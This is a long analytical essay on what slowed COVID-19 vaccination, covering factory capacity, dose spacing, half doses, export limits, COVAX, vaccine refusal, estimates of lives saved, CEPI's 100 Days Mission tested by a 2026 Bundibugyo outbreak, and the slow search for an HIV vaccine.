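If the FDA had authorized Moderna's vaccine six months earlier, on 18 June 2020, there would have been almost nothing to ship. A week before that date, Moderna had announced that it had made enough vaccine to start its phase 3 trial, which needed only about 30,000 doses, enough for 15,000 people. Pfizer had not yet chosen between its candidates. The best use of Moderna's 30,000 doses would have been in nursing homes. *Chapter 9* of the British chief medical officers' technical report on the pandemic gives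 an actuaries' estimate that vaccinating 20 care home residents prevents one death, which implies about 750 lives saved. Using the doses this way would have been worthwhile, but Moderna would have had to make more vaccine before it could start the trial.

Early authorization would have helped far more if the factories had started earlier too. Moderna did not sign with Lonza, its main contractor for bulk vaccine, until May. If it had signed in late January, when Bancel decided to make the vaccine in earnest, it might have had December's stock by September. But in January the vaccine was still only a genetic sequence, and nobody offered to pay for manufacturing to start that early.

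### What another factory was worth

The economists' figure of $5,800 for the social value of a vaccine course, which was priced at $6 to $40, is an average over the supply they expected for 2021. Castillo and colleagues started from the International Monetary Fund's estimate that the pandemic was costing the world about $500 billion a month in lost output. They doubled this to account for deaths, illness and lost schooling. The doubling was cautious, since a fuller estimate of the losses in the United States alone was more than five times the country's lost output. They then calculated how much sooner a given factory capacity would end the losses.

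| Capacity (courses a year) | Total benefit over two years | Benefit per course of the last billion added | Months to vaccinate 70% of rich countries | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | $10.5 trillion | $10,500 | 31.5 | 66 |
| 2 billion | $15.0 trillion | $4,500 | 16.5 | 33.7 |
| 3 billion | $17.4 trillion | $2,400 | 11.5 | 23 |
| 4 billion | $18.8 trillion | $1,400 | 9 | 17.6 |
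| 5 billion | $19.7 trillion | $900 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

A government deciding whether to pay for one more factory should look at the benefit of the last billion courses of capacity. That benefit falls quickly as capacity grows, because the first doses go to the people who need them most, and it also falls with delay. Even so, an extra billion courses of capacity that opened only in July 2021 would have been worth $576 a course. At the top price of $40, the purchase would have made sense unless that estimate was more than ten times too high.

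Ahuja and colleagues compared their model-based recommendations from August 2020 with the vaccine capacity governments had bought. They recommended more than twice the capacity the United States got, which they thought would have finished vaccination there in March 2021 instead of July. For the world, they recommended nearly twice the capacity, which they thought would have moved the finish from June 2022 to October 2021, with a benefit of $1.14 trillion. These dates assume that people accept the vaccine, and many Americans did not.

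A more serious doubt is whether extra money would have produced extra factories in time, since many industry experts believed there were hard limits. Ahuja and colleagues reply that capacity at the end of 2020 exceeded early forecasts, and they cite Pfizer's argument that earlier investment in its suppliers would have let it expand faster. But Pfizer had just missed its 2020 target, and Operation Warp Speed was far behind its own. Both sides were probably right over different periods, because extra money could add little capacity within three months but a good deal within twelve, which is an argument for having spent it sooner.

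The companies had little reason to build more manufacturing capacity. Ahuja and colleagues estimate that expanding capacity from two to three billion courses would produce $1.75 trillion in social value but only about $30 billion in revenue. The usual contracts made this worse because they specify a number of doses. A company earns the same from 100 million doses whether it delivers them in three months or nine, and the smaller factory that takes longer is cheaper to build. Governments could have avoided this problem by buying factory capacity instead of doses.

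Governments also had mixed motives for building more factories. Most of the benefit of another factory goes to people in other countries, who can't vote for the government that paid for it. If a vaccine fails, its factory looks like a waste of money, but nobody sees the deaths that result from building too few. Vaccines also had to compete for attention with much larger spending. The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that governments had spent trillions on fiscal support and "maybe $20 billion or so" on vaccines.

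The economists were judging governments by their own advice, so their judgment may be biased. Still, they gave the advice in 2020, and the group included Michael Kremer, who had won the Nobel prize in economics the year before. An AI adviser would have made the same case with the same arithmetic. It would have added something only by finding a way to share the cost among governments that each preferred to let others pay.

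### Twelve weeks between doses

A country can change how it uses its doses overnight, while factories take months to expand. On 30 December 2020, Britain's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) advised giving second doses up to 12 weeks after the first, instead of three or four. Alpha, a faster-spreading variant, was filling hospitals, and the committee wanted as many people as possible to have one dose.

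In Pfizer's trial, efficacy between the first and second doses was 52%. Most of the cases among vaccinated people in that period came soon after the injection, before immunity had developed. JCVI's *Optimising the COVID-19 vaccination programme for maximum short-term impact* (2021) puts efficacy at 89% for days 15 to 21 alone, with a plausible range of 52% to 97%. For AstraZeneca's vaccine, Public Health England (PHE, 2021) reported 12 cases among 7,998 people after one dose and 44 among 7,982 controls, counting from day 22, which gives an efficacy of 73%. PHE also reported 92% for Moderna's vaccine.

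With 100 doses, a country can vaccinate 100 people once or 50 people twice. If one dose is 89% effective and two are 95%, the single doses give the equivalent of full protection for 89 people, and the double doses for 47 or 48. Giving single doses provides more protection overall as long as one dose is more than half as effective as two, and even the low end of JCVI's range was above that threshold.

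But JCVI did not know how long one dose of Pfizer's vaccine would last, because trial participants were due their second after three weeks. It relied on experience with other vaccines, for which a longer gap usually improves the response to the second dose. Manufacturers and some professional groups objected. In a letter published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, defenders wrote that the shortage was "a reality that cannot be wished away." Independent SAGE's *comment on proposal to reschedule second dose* (2021), from a group of scientists often critical of the government, called the decision finely balanced and justifiable only alongside a serious effort to suppress infections.

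Later evidence supported the change. *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting* (Keeling, Moore and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the longer gap prevented 4,000 to 9,000 deaths in England by September 2021, though the totals in its table imply about 8,000 to 14,000. The estimate comes from fitting a model to England's epidemic and rerunning it with a three-week gap and the same number of injections each day. *Delaying second doses of vaccine reduced COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths* (O'Hare) reports that a separate Imperial College London model gives about 10,000, or 15% of the deaths expected with the short gap. Both models assume that England would have reopened on the same schedule even with fuller hospitals. It probably would have reopened more slowly, so the longer gap may have prevented fewer deaths than they estimate.

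The benefit came partly from better immunity. Two doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine produced neutralizing antibody levels more than twice as high when given 12 weeks apart as when given four weeks apart. Britain shortened the gap to eight weeks in May 2021, when one dose turned out to protect less well against the Delta variant.

The United States kept the gap between doses at three or four weeks. By 27 March 2021 it had given about 148 million doses to 92 million people, so about 56 million were second doses. With a 12-week gap, it could have given about 50 million more Americans a first dose by then, allowing for people whose second dose would already have been due. The FDA had the same Pfizer and Moderna trial data as JCVI, and in early January it called changes to the dosing schedule premature. The two bodies saw their jobs differently. JCVI regularly recommends schedules that differ from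 the licensed one, while the FDA wanted to stay with what the trials had tested. Better analysis might have moved the FDA a little, but the arithmetic was simple enough that everyone involved could have done it.

### Half doses

A similar argument supported smaller doses. Moderna's phase 2 trial had compared doses of 50 and 100 micrograms in 600 people and found similar antibody levels. On 3 January 2021 Moncef Slaoui, Warp Speed's chief scientist, said that officials were discussing half doses for younger adults with Moderna and the FDA. Each vial could then have vaccinated twice as many of those adults, which would have helped whether mRNA or filled vials were in short supply. The FDA rejected the idea the next day.

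Decision-makers had weaker evidence here than for the 12-week gap. They had antibody measurements from a few hundred people and no efficacy results, and nobody knew yet what level of antibodies was enough to protect people. But Pfizer's vaccine worked as well as Moderna's with less than a third of the mRNA. And during a yellow fever outbreak in 2016, health workers in Kinshasa had stretched a scarce vaccine by giving more than seven million people a fifth of the normal dose. Still, the worry about going too low was reasonable, as the failure of CureVac's 12-microgram dose showed a few months later.

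According to Więcek, later trials seemed to confirm that smaller doses would work, but the results came too late to matter, and no country used smaller doses for first courses. Moderna did halve its dose for boosters. No company had a reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars testing a slightly weaker version of its own product.

A government could have run the test itself by comparing doses within its vaccination campaign, with no placebo group, as Castillo and colleagues suggested. In late January 2021 the United States was giving over a million injections a day. If it had randomly assigned 200,000 people to full or half doses, then at the infection rates in Moderna's trial, the full-dose group would have had about 30 cases a month at 94% efficacy, and the half-dose group about 75 at 85% efficacy. The results could have come by early April, too late to help most Americans but in time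 for the rest of the world. Britain came closest to having an organization for this kind of question. Its research consortium on vaccine schedules, founded in 2017, turned to studying how to mix vaccines and choose boosters.

### The slow American start

Federal officials had said that 20 million Americans would be vaccinated by the end of December 2020, but the CDC had recorded fewer than three million injections by then. States told GAO that they did not know how many doses they would get or when, so they could not book halls or staff. Federal planners had worked with the states, but some local health departments and clinics that would give the injections had taken no part in the planning. By the time vaccinations began, the CDC had given or promised states and cities about $340 million to prepare, less than 3% of the initial awards to the vaccine companies.

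Officials also changed course without warning. On 12 January the health secretary recommended opening vaccination to everyone over 65, before more doses had arrived and with little or no local planning. Pfizer's vaccine came in boxes of about a thousand doses that had to stay extremely cold, which suited few places other than big hospitals.

The government already had planning software called Tiberius, built by Palantir, which helped divide the doses among the states. In the second week the states got fewer doses than they expected, and General Gustave Perna, who ran the logistics, apologized for having counted doses that had not yet cleared their quality checks. Tiberius could not allocate doses well from a wrong count. A system that tracked each batch through testing and gave every clinic a delivery forecast with a realistic margin of error would have helped a lot.

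Of the obstacles after authorization, the slow use of distributed doses was the one that better planning could have eased most. At the end of most months from February on, Americans had used a little under 80% of the doses distributed. If they had used 78% by the end of January, they would have given about eight million more injections by then, when some 3,000 people a day were dying. The problem was largely over within ten weeks.

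### Export limits and COVAX

In February 2021 Ahuja and colleagues wrote that countries had so far honored most contracts to export vaccines, but that soon changed. The European Union had begun requiring export permits at the end of January, and in March Italy used the rule to block 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. The United States kept nearly all the doses made in its factories, including tens of millions of AstraZeneca doses that the FDA had not authorized, before lending about four million of those to Mexico and Canada. India's restrictions did the most harm. When infections surged there in late March, the government halted most exports by the Serum Institute, the world's largest vaccine maker, until the autumn.

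COVAX, a scheme led by Gavi, CEPI and the WHO to buy vaccines jointly and share them among countries, had counted on the Serum Institute for most of its early supply. It had planned to deliver two billion doses in 2021, but delivered fewer than 100 million by the end of June and about 900 million by the end of the year. By then fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters in rich ones.

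COVAX was also late in the queue for doses. By the end of 2020 it had raised about $2.4 billion for poorer countries, while the United States alone had committed more than five times as much. According to Ahuja and colleagues, rich countries did not buy through COVAX because they could do better by making their own deals. A joint scheme that hands out doses in proportion to population gives nothing extra to a country willing to pay for more.

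The governments involved understood what they were doing. An Indian minister who allowed vaccine exports in April 2021, while hospitals were running out of oxygen, would have been putting foreigners ahead of voters, and a better forecast would not have changed that. Governments also had leverage over each other through supply chains. Production was split across countries, as Bown (2022) describes, so a country could block exports of ingredients as well as finished doses.

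Better planning could have helped a little. Castillo and colleagues describe an exchange in which a country without ultracold freezers could trade its Pfizer doses for a larger number of another vaccine, and software is good at finding such trades. Building more factories would have helped more, since a country with enough vaccine has less reason to block exports. Castillo and colleagues estimate that increasing capacity from three to five billion courses a year would let rich countries finish vaccinating four months sooner and the world nearly nine months sooner.

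Donated doses often arrived close to their expiry dates, and Nigeria destroyed about a million of them in December 2021. By June 2022 supply was no longer the main obstacle, but only 13% of people in low-income countries had completed a first course. Many of these countries lacked the staff and cold storage to use vaccine that came in unpredictable bursts, and people who had already been through several waves had less reason to want it.

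### Refusal where there was plenty

Every American adult was eligible for vaccination by 19 April 2021. Injections peaked that month at more than three million a day, then fell quickly as clinics ran out of willing people. In early July about 67% of American adults had received at least one dose. In England, which had started vaccinating only six days before the United States, the figure that month was almost 87%, according to Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*.

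Vaccine refusal probably caused more American deaths than any delay in the FDA's review. In the summer of 2021, after the Delta variant took over, the CDC found that unvaccinated people were about 11 times as likely to die of COVID-19 as vaccinated people. KFF, a health policy research group, estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 American deaths between June 2021 and March 2022, or 60% of adult COVID-19 deaths in that period. The estimate assumes that the vaccine would have protected the people who refused it as well as it protected those who took it, which is roughly right. In the modeling of earlier vaccines, a 30-day head start would have prevented about 53,000 American deaths by July 2021.

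People refused vaccination for different reasons. Hallett found that many in Britain worried about safety and side effects, and that false information online made this worse. Hallett also found that uptake was lower in poorer areas and some ethnic minority communities, partly because people there distrusted the authorities. In the United States, uptake also differed by political party. In KFF's polls in the autumn of 2021, about 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans said they had received at least one dose. Some health workers refused too, and stakeholders told GAO that clinics had lacked an authoritative source to answer their staff's questions.

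Better information would have persuaded some of these people, but it would have done little for those who distrusted its source. Regulators also had to contend with distrust when they found a real harm. On 13 April 2021, American officials recommended pausing Janssen's vaccine after six reports of a rare and severe blood clot. The pause showed that the safety system worked. It may also have discouraged people from getting vaccinated, but that's hard to tell because vaccinations were about to fall anyway.

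Rules changed behavior more reliably than messages did. In July 2021 President Emmanuel Macron announced that people in France would need a certificate of vaccination, recovery or a negative test to enter cafés, trains and other public places. Economists modeled what would have happened without the certificate and estimated that it raised uptake by 13 percentage points by the end of the year and prevented about 4,000 deaths. The policy also led to large weekly protests, and a government with less authority might not have been able to sustain it.

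AI might help persuade people to get vaccinated. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in Science that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had chosen by about 20% on average. The chatbot answered each person's own arguments with evidence, and the effect lasted at least two months. A health service could offer millions of these conversations, which it could not do with doctors. But the experiment measured beliefs, not vaccinations, and people who distrust the government may not trust a chatbot that the government recommends.

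## The plan for a vaccine in 100 days

Epidemiologists have tried to estimate how many lives an earlier COVID-19 vaccine would have saved, and how many more could have been saved by making and delivering doses faster. Much of this work concerns a goal that CEPI set in 2021 and describes in *The 100 Days Mission*: to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. CEPI compares this with the 326 days between the release of the COVID-19 virus's genome and Britain's authorization of Pfizer's vaccine, the first for the disease.

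### How many lives the real vaccines saved

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths vaccines averted in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, from 8 December 2020 to 8 December 2021. Their estimate was 14.4 million based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths and 19.8 million based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. Excess deaths are the better guide to the size of the pandemic because many countries register deaths poorly, but for those countries the excess deaths are themselves estimates from a model built by The Economist.

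The WHO wanted every country to fully vaccinate 40% of its people by the end of 2021, but 96 of the countries in the model fell short. Meeting the target would have averted another 599,300 deaths. That would have added only 3% to the world total of lives saved, but more than doubled the number in low-income countries. A separate study, reported by the USC Schaeffer Center, found that sharing doses among 141 countries by population would have saved about 670,000 more lives.

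In July 2025 John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues published a much lower estimate of the deaths prevented by vaccination. EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* reports the estimate as 2.5 million, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. That is one death prevented for every 5,400 doses. HealthDay reports that about 90% of the people saved were 60 or older. The estimate is an eighth of Watson and colleagues' larger figure, even though it runs to October 2024 and theirs covers only one year.

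The two groups used different methods to estimate what would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues used each country's deaths to estimate how much people were exposing each other to the virus throughout 2021. They then simulated the year with the same exposure but no vaccines, which produced enormous waves of infection. Ioannidis's group divided infected people by whether they caught the virus before or after vaccination, and before or after the Omicron variant arrived, and estimated how many died. His co-authors told SciTechDaily that this method requires fewer assumptions about the course of the pandemic. It also counts few of the deaths that vaccines averted by preventing infections.

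But reduced transmission explains only a small part of the gap. Watson and colleagues attribute 15.5 million of their 19.8 million averted deaths to vaccines directly protecting the people who received them. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about how many people would have caught the virus without vaccines, and how many of those would have died. Ioannidis has long argued for lower death rates than most epidemiologists use.

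There are reasons to doubt both numbers. In high-income countries, Watson and colleagues' simulation adds 8.0 million deaths in a single year, more than three times as many as those countries had actually suffered since the pandemic began. Governments facing that many deaths would have kept restrictions in place instead of reopening offices and restaurants in the summer of 2021, so part of the vaccines' benefit was allowing countries to reopen rather than preventing deaths.

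Ioannidis's estimate that vaccines saved 2.5 million lives worldwide over almost four years looks too low. KFF's figure of 234,000 preventable American deaths between June 2021 and March 2022 covered only unvaccinated adults. At least twice as many adults had been vaccinated, and they were older on average, so vaccines probably saved close to half a million of them in those ten months, in a country with 4% of the world's people.

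The economist David Paton objects in UnHerd (2025) that both groups assumed vaccines save lives, so neither could have found that vaccines saved no lives. This is true of their models, but the assumption is based on trials and on comparisons of vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

The uncertainty matters less for deciding whether the money was well spent. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing, making and delivering the vaccines cost $79.4 billion. Using Watson and colleagues' estimate of deaths, it finds a return of at least $60 for every dollar. If the vaccines did only an eighth as much good, the return would still be more than $7. Delivery accounts for about 11% of the cost, although this is based on the same figure, $3.70 per person vaccinated, for every country.

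### Replaying the pandemic with a vaccine in April 2020

*Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) extended the same model to estimate what would have happened if vaccination had started on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the virus's genome was published. CEPI paid for the study, though the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it.

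The model divides each country's people into those who can still catch the virus, those who have caught it but can't yet pass it on, those who are infectious, and those who have recovered. It also accounts for age, vaccination, fading immunity and boosters. The researchers started with excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, again without China, and worked backward to the infections that would have caused them. They then used the rise and fall of infections to estimate how many people each infected person would have infected if nobody had been immune. This number, written *R*t, rises when people mix more and falls when a government orders a lockdown.

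They then moved every country's vaccination campaign 232 days earlier, simulated the epidemic again and compared the resulting deaths with the actual deaths. They did this with 100 sets of plausible values for each country to get a range.

Countries that were late to start vaccinating also start late in the model. India gave its first injections on 16 January 2021, so in the model it starts at the end of May 2020. By 20 April 2021, when the Delta wave was building there, India would have had the coverage it actually reached in December 2021.

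By the end of 2021, the earlier start would have averted 8.33 million more deaths (range 7.70 to 8.68 million), or 57% of the excess deaths in the period. The table compares this with Watson and colleagues' estimate, based on excess deaths, of how many deaths the real vaccines averted.

| Countries by income | Deaths averted by the real vaccines in their first year | Further deaths averted by a vaccine in 100 days | Further deaths averted per 1,000 people |
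| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 8.0 million | 1.33 million | 1.10 |
| Upper-middle | 4.2 million | 1.94 million | 1.70 |
| Lower-middle | 7.4 million | 4.80 million | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.18 million | 0.26 million | 0.41 |
| World | 19.8 million | 8.33 million | 1.32 |

More than half of the deaths averted are in lower-middle-income countries, many of which had vaccinated few people when the Delta variant arrived. Rich countries had already vaccinated most people at risk by then. Low-income countries avert the fewest deaths per person, partly because their populations are young and partly because the model does not speed up their slow vaccination campaigns. When the lives saved are given a money value, high-income countries receive 57% of the benefit but account for only 16% of the deaths averted, because economists scale the value of a life to a country's income.

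The 8.33 million estimate is more reliable than the 19.8 million estimate in one respect, because an earlier vaccine can't avert more deaths than actually happened. The 19.8 million estimate has no such limit, since the number of deaths in a world without vaccines depends on the modeler's assumptions.

Barnsley and colleagues also modelled two improvements on top of the earlier start. In one, factories produce enough for every country to begin vaccinating on 20 April 2020, and shortages never reduce the weekly number of injections. In the other, stronger health systems and fairer distribution get every country to 40% coverage within a year. With both, the number of deaths averted rises to 11.01 million.

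These figures assume that governments keep the same restrictions for the same length of time, which the researchers think unlikely. So they also modeled governments that reopen once enough people have been vaccinated. The threshold in rich countries is 80% of adults for the fast version, and elsewhere it is 80% of people over 60.

| Restrictions | Deaths averted by a vaccine in 100 days | With manufacturing and health systems as well |
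| --- | --- | --- |
| As they really were | 8.33 million | 11.01 million |
| Lifted gradually, schools first | 7.12 million | 10.30 million |
| Lifted over two months | 5.76 million | 9.20 million |

With fast reopening, the average country would have had 70 fewer days of restrictions from the earlier vaccine alone, and 133 fewer with the other improvements. Improvements in manufacturing and health systems would have saved an additional 3.4 million lives in this case, instead of 2.7 million. Since governments were desperate to reopen, the bottom row is probably the most realistic of the three.

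### What the earlier start takes for granted

Moving the vaccination campaigns 232 days earlier assumes that the factories were also ready 232 days earlier. The United States had given 240 million injections by the end of April 2021, so in the model it reaches that number around 10 September 2020. In reality, Moderna was still recruiting for its phase 3 trial that week. The 8.33 million therefore includes the benefit of factories that did not yet exist.

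CEPI's goal is also more modest than what the model assumes. CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready to manufacture at scale by day 100, while Barnsley and colleagues assume vaccinations begin that day. If each day of the head start saved the same number of lives, each month between authorization and the first large deliveries would reduce the 8.33 million lives saved by about 1.1 million.

The model also assumes that the early vaccine would have been as effective as the ones that succeeded in trials, but after 100 days governments might have chosen one that later failed, like CureVac's. It also assumes that people would have been just as willing to take a vaccine with only a few weeks of safety data. They might have been less willing, as Russia found with Sputnik V, though Americans were more willing to take a vaccine in the spring of 2020, before the issue became so political.

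The split of credit between speed and delivery depends on which is added first. Barnsley and colleagues always added the earlier start first and credited the other improvements with whatever benefit remained. They did not model better manufacturing and delivery on the real timetable. Watson and colleagues' 40% target is a rough substitute for that scenario, and using it to add delivery first changes the split considerably.

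| Order | Credit to the earlier start | Credit to manufacturing and delivery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier start first | 8.33 million | 2.68 million |
| Manufacturing and delivery first | about 10.4 million | about 0.6 million |

The second row probably understates the benefit of better delivery, because the 40% target is a smaller improvement than the one in the first row. But the difference also has a real cause. By the time vaccines reached poorer countries in 2021, many of the people they could have saved had already died or recovered, so delivering them faster did less good than it would have a year earlier, and having vaccines earlier and delivering them better each make the other more valuable.

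The same thing happens in a more extreme form within the 8.33 million. Authorizing a vaccine in April 2020 would have saved nobody if there were no doses, and neither would having doses that no one was allowed to use. Whichever came second would appear to have saved everyone. The 8.33 million is therefore the value of having faster science, faster regulation and factories all at once, and can't be attributed to any one of them.

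### How CEPI hopes to reach day 100

CEPI's plan consists mostly of work done before an outbreak. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) lists what has to be ready. Lurie and Kelland both work for CEPI. Barnsley and colleagues give a similar list that also includes libraries of vaccines. The last two columns of the table are a judgment based on the experience of 2020.

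| Stage | What should be ready beforehand | What it depends on most | Where AI could help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing the threat | Surveillance and early warning | Laboratories, and officials willing to report | Sorting reports, forecasting spread |
| Design | Research on dangerous virus families and a library of vaccines | Prior research | Proposing antigens, especially for the library |
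| First batch | Adaptable vaccine methods | Prior research and a factory | A little, in planning |
| First human trials | Trial sites and protocols | Trial reform | Drafting protocols, cleaning data |
| Evidence for authorization | Quick measurements of immune response | Prior research and regulators | Finding which measurements predict protection |
| Production and delivery | Regional factories, money and clinics | Standing factories and funding | Forecasting shortages, allocating doses |

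Moderna gave its first injection 65 days after the genome was published, which left 35 of the 100 days. A volunteer needed 42 days to get two doses and develop full immunity, so even with perfect organization after the first injection, Moderna could not have finished its smallest trial in time.

Starting sooner would help. If researchers made a first batch and completed its sterility test by day 35, then immediately injected a few hundred people, those people would have had both doses and developed antibodies by day 77. That would leave about three weeks for analysis and an authorization decision. This schedule is possible, but researchers would know only about antibodies and common side effects, because they could not have run an ordinary efficacy trial by then.

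The plan then depends on whether researchers already have a correlate of protection, a measurable immune response that predicts whether a vaccine will protect people. For an unfamiliar virus they would not, so a regulator would have to authorize the vaccine for a limited group and learn from its use whether it protected them. AI could help find correlates, but only from data on people who were vaccinated and then exposed.

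Someone has to pay the staff of a factory kept in reserve even when they have nothing urgent to make, and Emergent's reserve plant in Baltimore was short of trained people when the pandemic came. Factories that make other vaccines between emergencies would probably work better, because their staff stay in practice.

### An outbreak that tested the plan

In mid-May 2026 an outbreak of Bundibugyo ebolavirus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo became an international emergency. No vaccine had been licensed for Bundibugyo. The existing Ebola vaccines target a different virus in the same group, the one that caused the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

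The early stages went quickly. The emergency declaration came 12 days after the first reports to the WHO, compared with 138 days in West Africa. Within three days of the declaration, CEPI activated networks of laboratories, manufacturers, trial researchers and regulators that it had set up in advance. Within two weeks it was funding three vaccines, each made by a different method. The Serum Institute of India made enough of the active ingredient for the first trials of Oxford University's candidate in 14 days. Researchers injected the first volunteers 80 days after the country reported its first case, less than half the time it took in West Africa.

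Even so, this was no faster than Moderna's 65 days, though Moderna's count began with a published genome. On day 100, two vaccines were in phase 1 and none had been approved. Lurie and Kelland wrote that CEPI still needed $128 million to keep the program on track, and that the late trials would be delayed without it. They also thought that case reporting and contact tracing were too weak to support a vaccination campaign. By 13 September there had been more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026).

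CEPI's researchers had started designing vaccines within days, so a better design tool would have saved very little time. The response was short of money for late trials and of health workers to find cases and trace their contacts. Forecasting might help a little more than a design tool. In September CEPI gave $3.9 million to three projects that combine case reports, genomes and data on people's movements, partly to help plan vaccine trials, though a trial still needs people on site to run it.

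CEPI has an interest in presenting the response as a partial success that more money would complete. Jomard (2026) is more critical, writing in *Three Questions the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Asks of CEPI’s 100 Days Mission* that neither international nor local organizations had acted fast enough to keep up with the outbreak.

### What governments have done

The G7 and G20 endorsed the 100 Days Mission, but governments have been less consistent about paying for it. In September 2026, Norway pledged $106 million and Britain up to $134 million toward CEPI's plan for 2027 to 2031 (CEPI, 2026). Together, the pledges equal about 0.3% of what the world spent on COVID-19 vaccines through 2021. Some governments have also started to rehearse their response to an outbreak. CEPI's *Indonesia steps up Southeast Asia’s outbreak preparedness with pandemic simulation exercise* (2026) describes one such exercise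 in Jakarta with more than 120 experts. Defense ministries may also be able to help because they already have laboratories and transport. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026) examines how they could work with health agencies.

The United States has moved the other way. On 5 August 2025 its health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against infections of the nose and throat such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to other methods, including vaccines made from whole viruses. The department had already canceled its funding for Moderna's bird flu vaccine in May.

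Kennedy was right that protection against COVID-19 infection faded, especially once Omicron arrived, but protection against death held up much better. His decision also fits poorly with the goal of speed, because makers of mRNA vaccines only have to change the sequence, while makers of whole-virus vaccines have to grow the virus. The decision does not rule out a vaccine in 100 days, since Oxford's Bundibugyo candidate uses a harmless carrier virus and was ready for trials about as quickly. But it leaves fewer companies practiced in the method that produced the first two COVID-19 vaccines authorized in the United States. The evidence on mRNA vaccines was public, and many scientists had presented it to the department, so a cleverer adviser would probably have received the same response.

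Countries have also tried to agree in advance on sharing. On 20 May 2025, the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO calls the first of its kind. The United States had announced it was leaving the WHO and took no part in the final talks.

Under the central bargain, countries promptly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies make from them. Manufacturers who join would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Roughly nine billion COVID-19 vaccine doses were administered in 2021, so 20% would have been about 1.8 billion, twice what COVAX delivered. But doses made in India would still have needed permission to leave the country in April 2021. The promise to share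 sequences has a similar weakness, because the laboratories that held back the genome in January 2020 were obeying their own government.

Negotiators left the details of this bargain to an annex due by May 2026, but they missed that deadline. In September one of the agreement's architects warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). At that month's talks, countries still disagreed on which pathogens the system should cover, what a country must do when it finds one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that delegates from several countries nevertheless saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

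Two more weeks of talks in November went better. Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefit sharing (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). The new target is the May 2027 Assembly, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Countries can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

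## What limited the response to other diseases, and to engineered pathogens

COVID-19 is only one disease, and it was fairly easy to design a vaccine for it, partly because researchers had already spent years working on related coronaviruses. Four other diseases help show how typical it was.

| Disease | Design that worked | When doses were widely available | What took longest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
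| HIV | None, 43 years after the virus's discovery | Never | Finding a design |
| Influenza, 2009 | Within weeks, by adapting the seasonal vaccine | Late December 2009 in the United States | Growing the vaccine virus |
| Ebola, 2014–2015 | 2003, in monkeys | After the epidemic | Finding money for human trials |
| Mpox, 2022 | Licensed in 2019 | Autumn 2022 in the United States | Filling vials and inspecting the plant |
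| COVID-19 | January 2020 | April 2021 in the United States | Trials, then factories |

### HIV

In April 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. No regulator has licensed one yet. For most of the past two decades, governments and foundations have spent more than half a billion dollars a year trying to develop one, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the failure.

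Most people recover from COVID-19 or flu because their immune systems clear the virus, and a vaccine only has to prompt a similar response in advance. Hardly anyone clears HIV. It inserts its genes into the cells it infects, mutates so fast that a single patient carries many versions, and hides much of its surface under sugars. IAVI's *HIV Vaccines*, from a nonprofit that develops vaccines for neglected markets, acknowledges that traditional approaches have all failed. The best result came from Thailand in 2009, when a combination of two vaccines cut infections by 31%, less than the 50% minimum the FDA set for COVID-19 vaccines.

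Janssen used the same carrier virus in its HIV and COVID-19 vaccines, and was testing both in 2020. The FDA authorized the COVID-19 vaccine in February 2021, after a single dose showed about 66% efficacy. The HIV vaccine, which took four visits and included an extra protein, failed in a trial of about 2,600 young women in southern Africa that ended in 2021. A modified version failed in a trial of about 3,900 men and transgender people that ended in 2023. The difference in results can't be due to Janssen's managers or factories, so it must come mainly from the virus.

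Since 2009, researchers have isolated antibodies from people who had lived with HIV for years that block many variants of the virus. They now hope to train the immune system to make such antibodies through a series of injections. The first would activate the rare immune cells that could eventually make them, and later injections of different antigens would steer those cells toward doing so. AVAC's *State of the Field* (2025) describes two small trials that gave the first proof that such a series could start this process. Another phase 1 trial began in January 2026, according to IAVI (2026), but nobody has yet completed the process in people.

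A much better mind, or a model that predicts how antibodies develop, could do more than any reform to work out that series of antigens. Researchers would still have to try each step in people, so faster small trials would help too. Institutions can also make things worse. The American aid agency USAID withdrew its support in 2025, and some research programs closed. IAVI (2025) describes the year as a paradox of good results and lost funding. Restoring the money would pay for more attempts, but no one can say how many would be needed.

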